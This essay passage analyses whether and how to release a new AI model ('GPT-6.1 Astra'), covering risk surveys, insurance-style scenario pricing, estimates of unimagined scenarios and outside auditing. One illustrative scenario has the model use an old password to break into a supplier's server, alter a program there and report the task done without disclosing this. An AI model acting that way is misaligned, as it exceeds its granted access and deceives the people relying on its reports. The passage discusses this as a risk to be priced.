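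Testing also takes time, and new models are soon replaced. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days. If the $2 billion in extra benefits came evenly over 75 days, a 50-day test would forfeit two-thirds of them, and even a perfect test would be worth only about $330 million. OpenAI could still give selected customers the model during the test. Withholding it from everyone makes sense only if it is too dangerous even for those customers, or if a limited release would interfere with fixing it.

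### From general fears to one release

The calculation needs an estimate of how much one release changes the probability of a catastrophe. Expert surveys cover the much broader risk from AI in general. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among forecasters with strong records on other questions. In his comparison with Covid-19, Jones used 0.3 percent as a low figure for the next decade.

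Suppose the 0.3 percent is entirely extinction risk, divided equally among 100 major releases. Each release then has a 1 in 33,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, an expected loss of $2.4 trillion at $10 million per life. If limited release removed at least 1/1,200 of that risk, it would be worth giving up the $2 billion in benefits.

This apparently overwhelming argument for caution depends on dividing the risk equally. Most of the danger may come from a few future models far more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra, and much of it may arise inside companies regardless of what they release. A limited release might then remove a millionth of the risk or none of it. The surveys are a good reason to include extinction in the analysis, but they can't show whether the added probability from one release is above or below the break-even point.

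### Pricing a written scenario

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using methods from insurance to get more specific estimates. One group writes detailed scenarios of possible disasters. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Officials or company leaders use the totals, and the process starts again with new scenarios.

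The template is a US government exercise for insurers that cover terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a given hour and with a given wind, and to estimate their losses. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers know which buildings they cover and can calculate what it would cost to clean them up or close them. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for probabilities.

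In one possible scenario for GPT-6.1 Astra, an engineer at a payments company asks the model on a Friday evening to fix a failing software update before Monday. When the company's server blocks it, the model finds an old password, gets into a supplier's server, changes a program there and reports the job finished without mentioning any of this. By Monday, hundreds of other companies have installed the changed program and their payments fail.

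An underwriter can divide the story into questions that are easier to answer. With invented figures, suppose customers give the model 100,000 unattended jobs a year in which a server blocks it. In one in 1,000 of them it uses a password it shouldn't, and one in 50 of those break-ins spreads to other companies. That makes two such accidents a year. At $50 million each, the expected loss is

100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × $50 million = $100 million a year

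If a limited release involves a tenth as many jobs, its expected loss is $10 million, and full release adds another $90 million. One such scenario hardly affects a decision with $2 billion at stake. Twenty in a year would add $1.8 billion in expected losses, almost enough to decide against full release even without counting the risk of a catastrophe. The break-even probability of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 percent.

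Some of these inputs are measurable. OpenAI can count unattended jobs and test how often the model misuses a password, since it already tests for that sort of behavior. A security firm may know how quickly companies notice a changed program. The estimates would be rough, but critics could challenge each one separately, as they did with the arsenic estimates.

An obvious weakness of the method is that each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, yet people often find it more believable. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, so that nobody sets the probability of their own story. They argue that pricing scenarios can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since every step in an implausible chain of events has to be given a low probability.

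Underwriters have no claims history for AI catastrophes, however, so their probabilities would also be guesses. Insurers had a similar problem with terrorism. They could estimate the damage from a bomb much better than the chance that someone would set one off, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many refused to cover terrorism until the federal government agreed to pay part of the largest losses.

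An analyst can't estimate the cost of a disaster that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty of AI risk and don't claim to remove it. An analyst could at least estimate how many scenarios are missing, the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team writes 40 scenarios, another writes 30, and 12 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every scenario was equally easy to think of, the total would be about 40 × 30 / 12, or 100, and the teams would have found 58 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will think of the obvious scenarios first.

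### Who could check the inputs

OpenAI has most of the information and earns money from a release. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it would keep half of the $2 billion in extra benefits and that a catastrophe would cost its owners $250 billion. That loss is a fifth of the company's value in November, when Bloomberg says investors were valuing it at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's break-even probability is then 0.4 percent. At an average added probability of 0.3 percent, full release would be profitable for OpenAI, but its costs to society would exceed its benefits by $1 billion.

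Yet OpenAI did hold GPT-6.1 back, the day before its annual developer conference. This is some evidence that its safety staff can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that the company gives enough weight to harm to outsiders, because a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work mostly harms customers, who can switch to a competitor. Holding back a model would be stronger evidence of that if customers liked the fault and it endangered only other people.

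AISI is the most credible outside tester so far. It sells no AI models, it had access to GPT-6 Astra before release, and its results on supply-chain attacks were unfavorable to OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation organization, among those that examined the model's alignment. But testers need the developer's cooperation to get early access, and a developer that dislikes the results may grant less access next time. A legal right of access would remove that pressure on testers.

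It helps to use several testers because their results differ. Thezvi reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra found little progress in biology, while the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements. In cybersecurity, the testing firm Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI's own test found that the newer model turned recent browser flaws into working attacks in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent. A company that could choose which result to publish could support almost any conclusion about how much riskier its new model was. An auditor should therefore see every test the company ran, including abandoned ones, with the number of attempts and a sample of the raw records.

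Independent researchers could look for faults that neither the company nor its chosen testers thought of. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests programs for disclosing problems and legal protection for researchers, so that a company can't sue them for probing its model. But most outsiders get access only after release, so their findings usually come too late for the release decision. They are more useful for deciding whether to expand a limited release or withdraw a model.

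Insurers would have a better incentive than a paid reviewer, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover. But they would care only about losses up to the policy limit. An insurer that covers the first $1 billion of damage pays the same whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so you can't infer much from its premium about the chance of the larger loss.

All of these people would check the risks, but somebody also has to check the benefits. Economists could estimate them from usage records and customer trials, if OpenAI shared the data under a confidentiality agreement. Ideally, the economists would work separately from the people who estimate the risks, just as the Department of Energy separated its managers from its specialists when it compared nuclear waste sites. An auditor should also ask whether the company left out an option, such as a restricted version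 or a seven-week delay.

Some of the estimates could be tested soon after a release. If the underwriters predicted two cases a year of an AI agent spreading a faulty program to other companies, and ten occurred in the first six months, their method underestimated this harm about tenfold. OpenAI could then restrict the model, and the underwriters would have to revise their other estimates. This test works only for accidents frequent enough to count, and only if companies have to report them. A year without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether the added probability was 0 or 0.6 percent, since such a year is likely in both cases.
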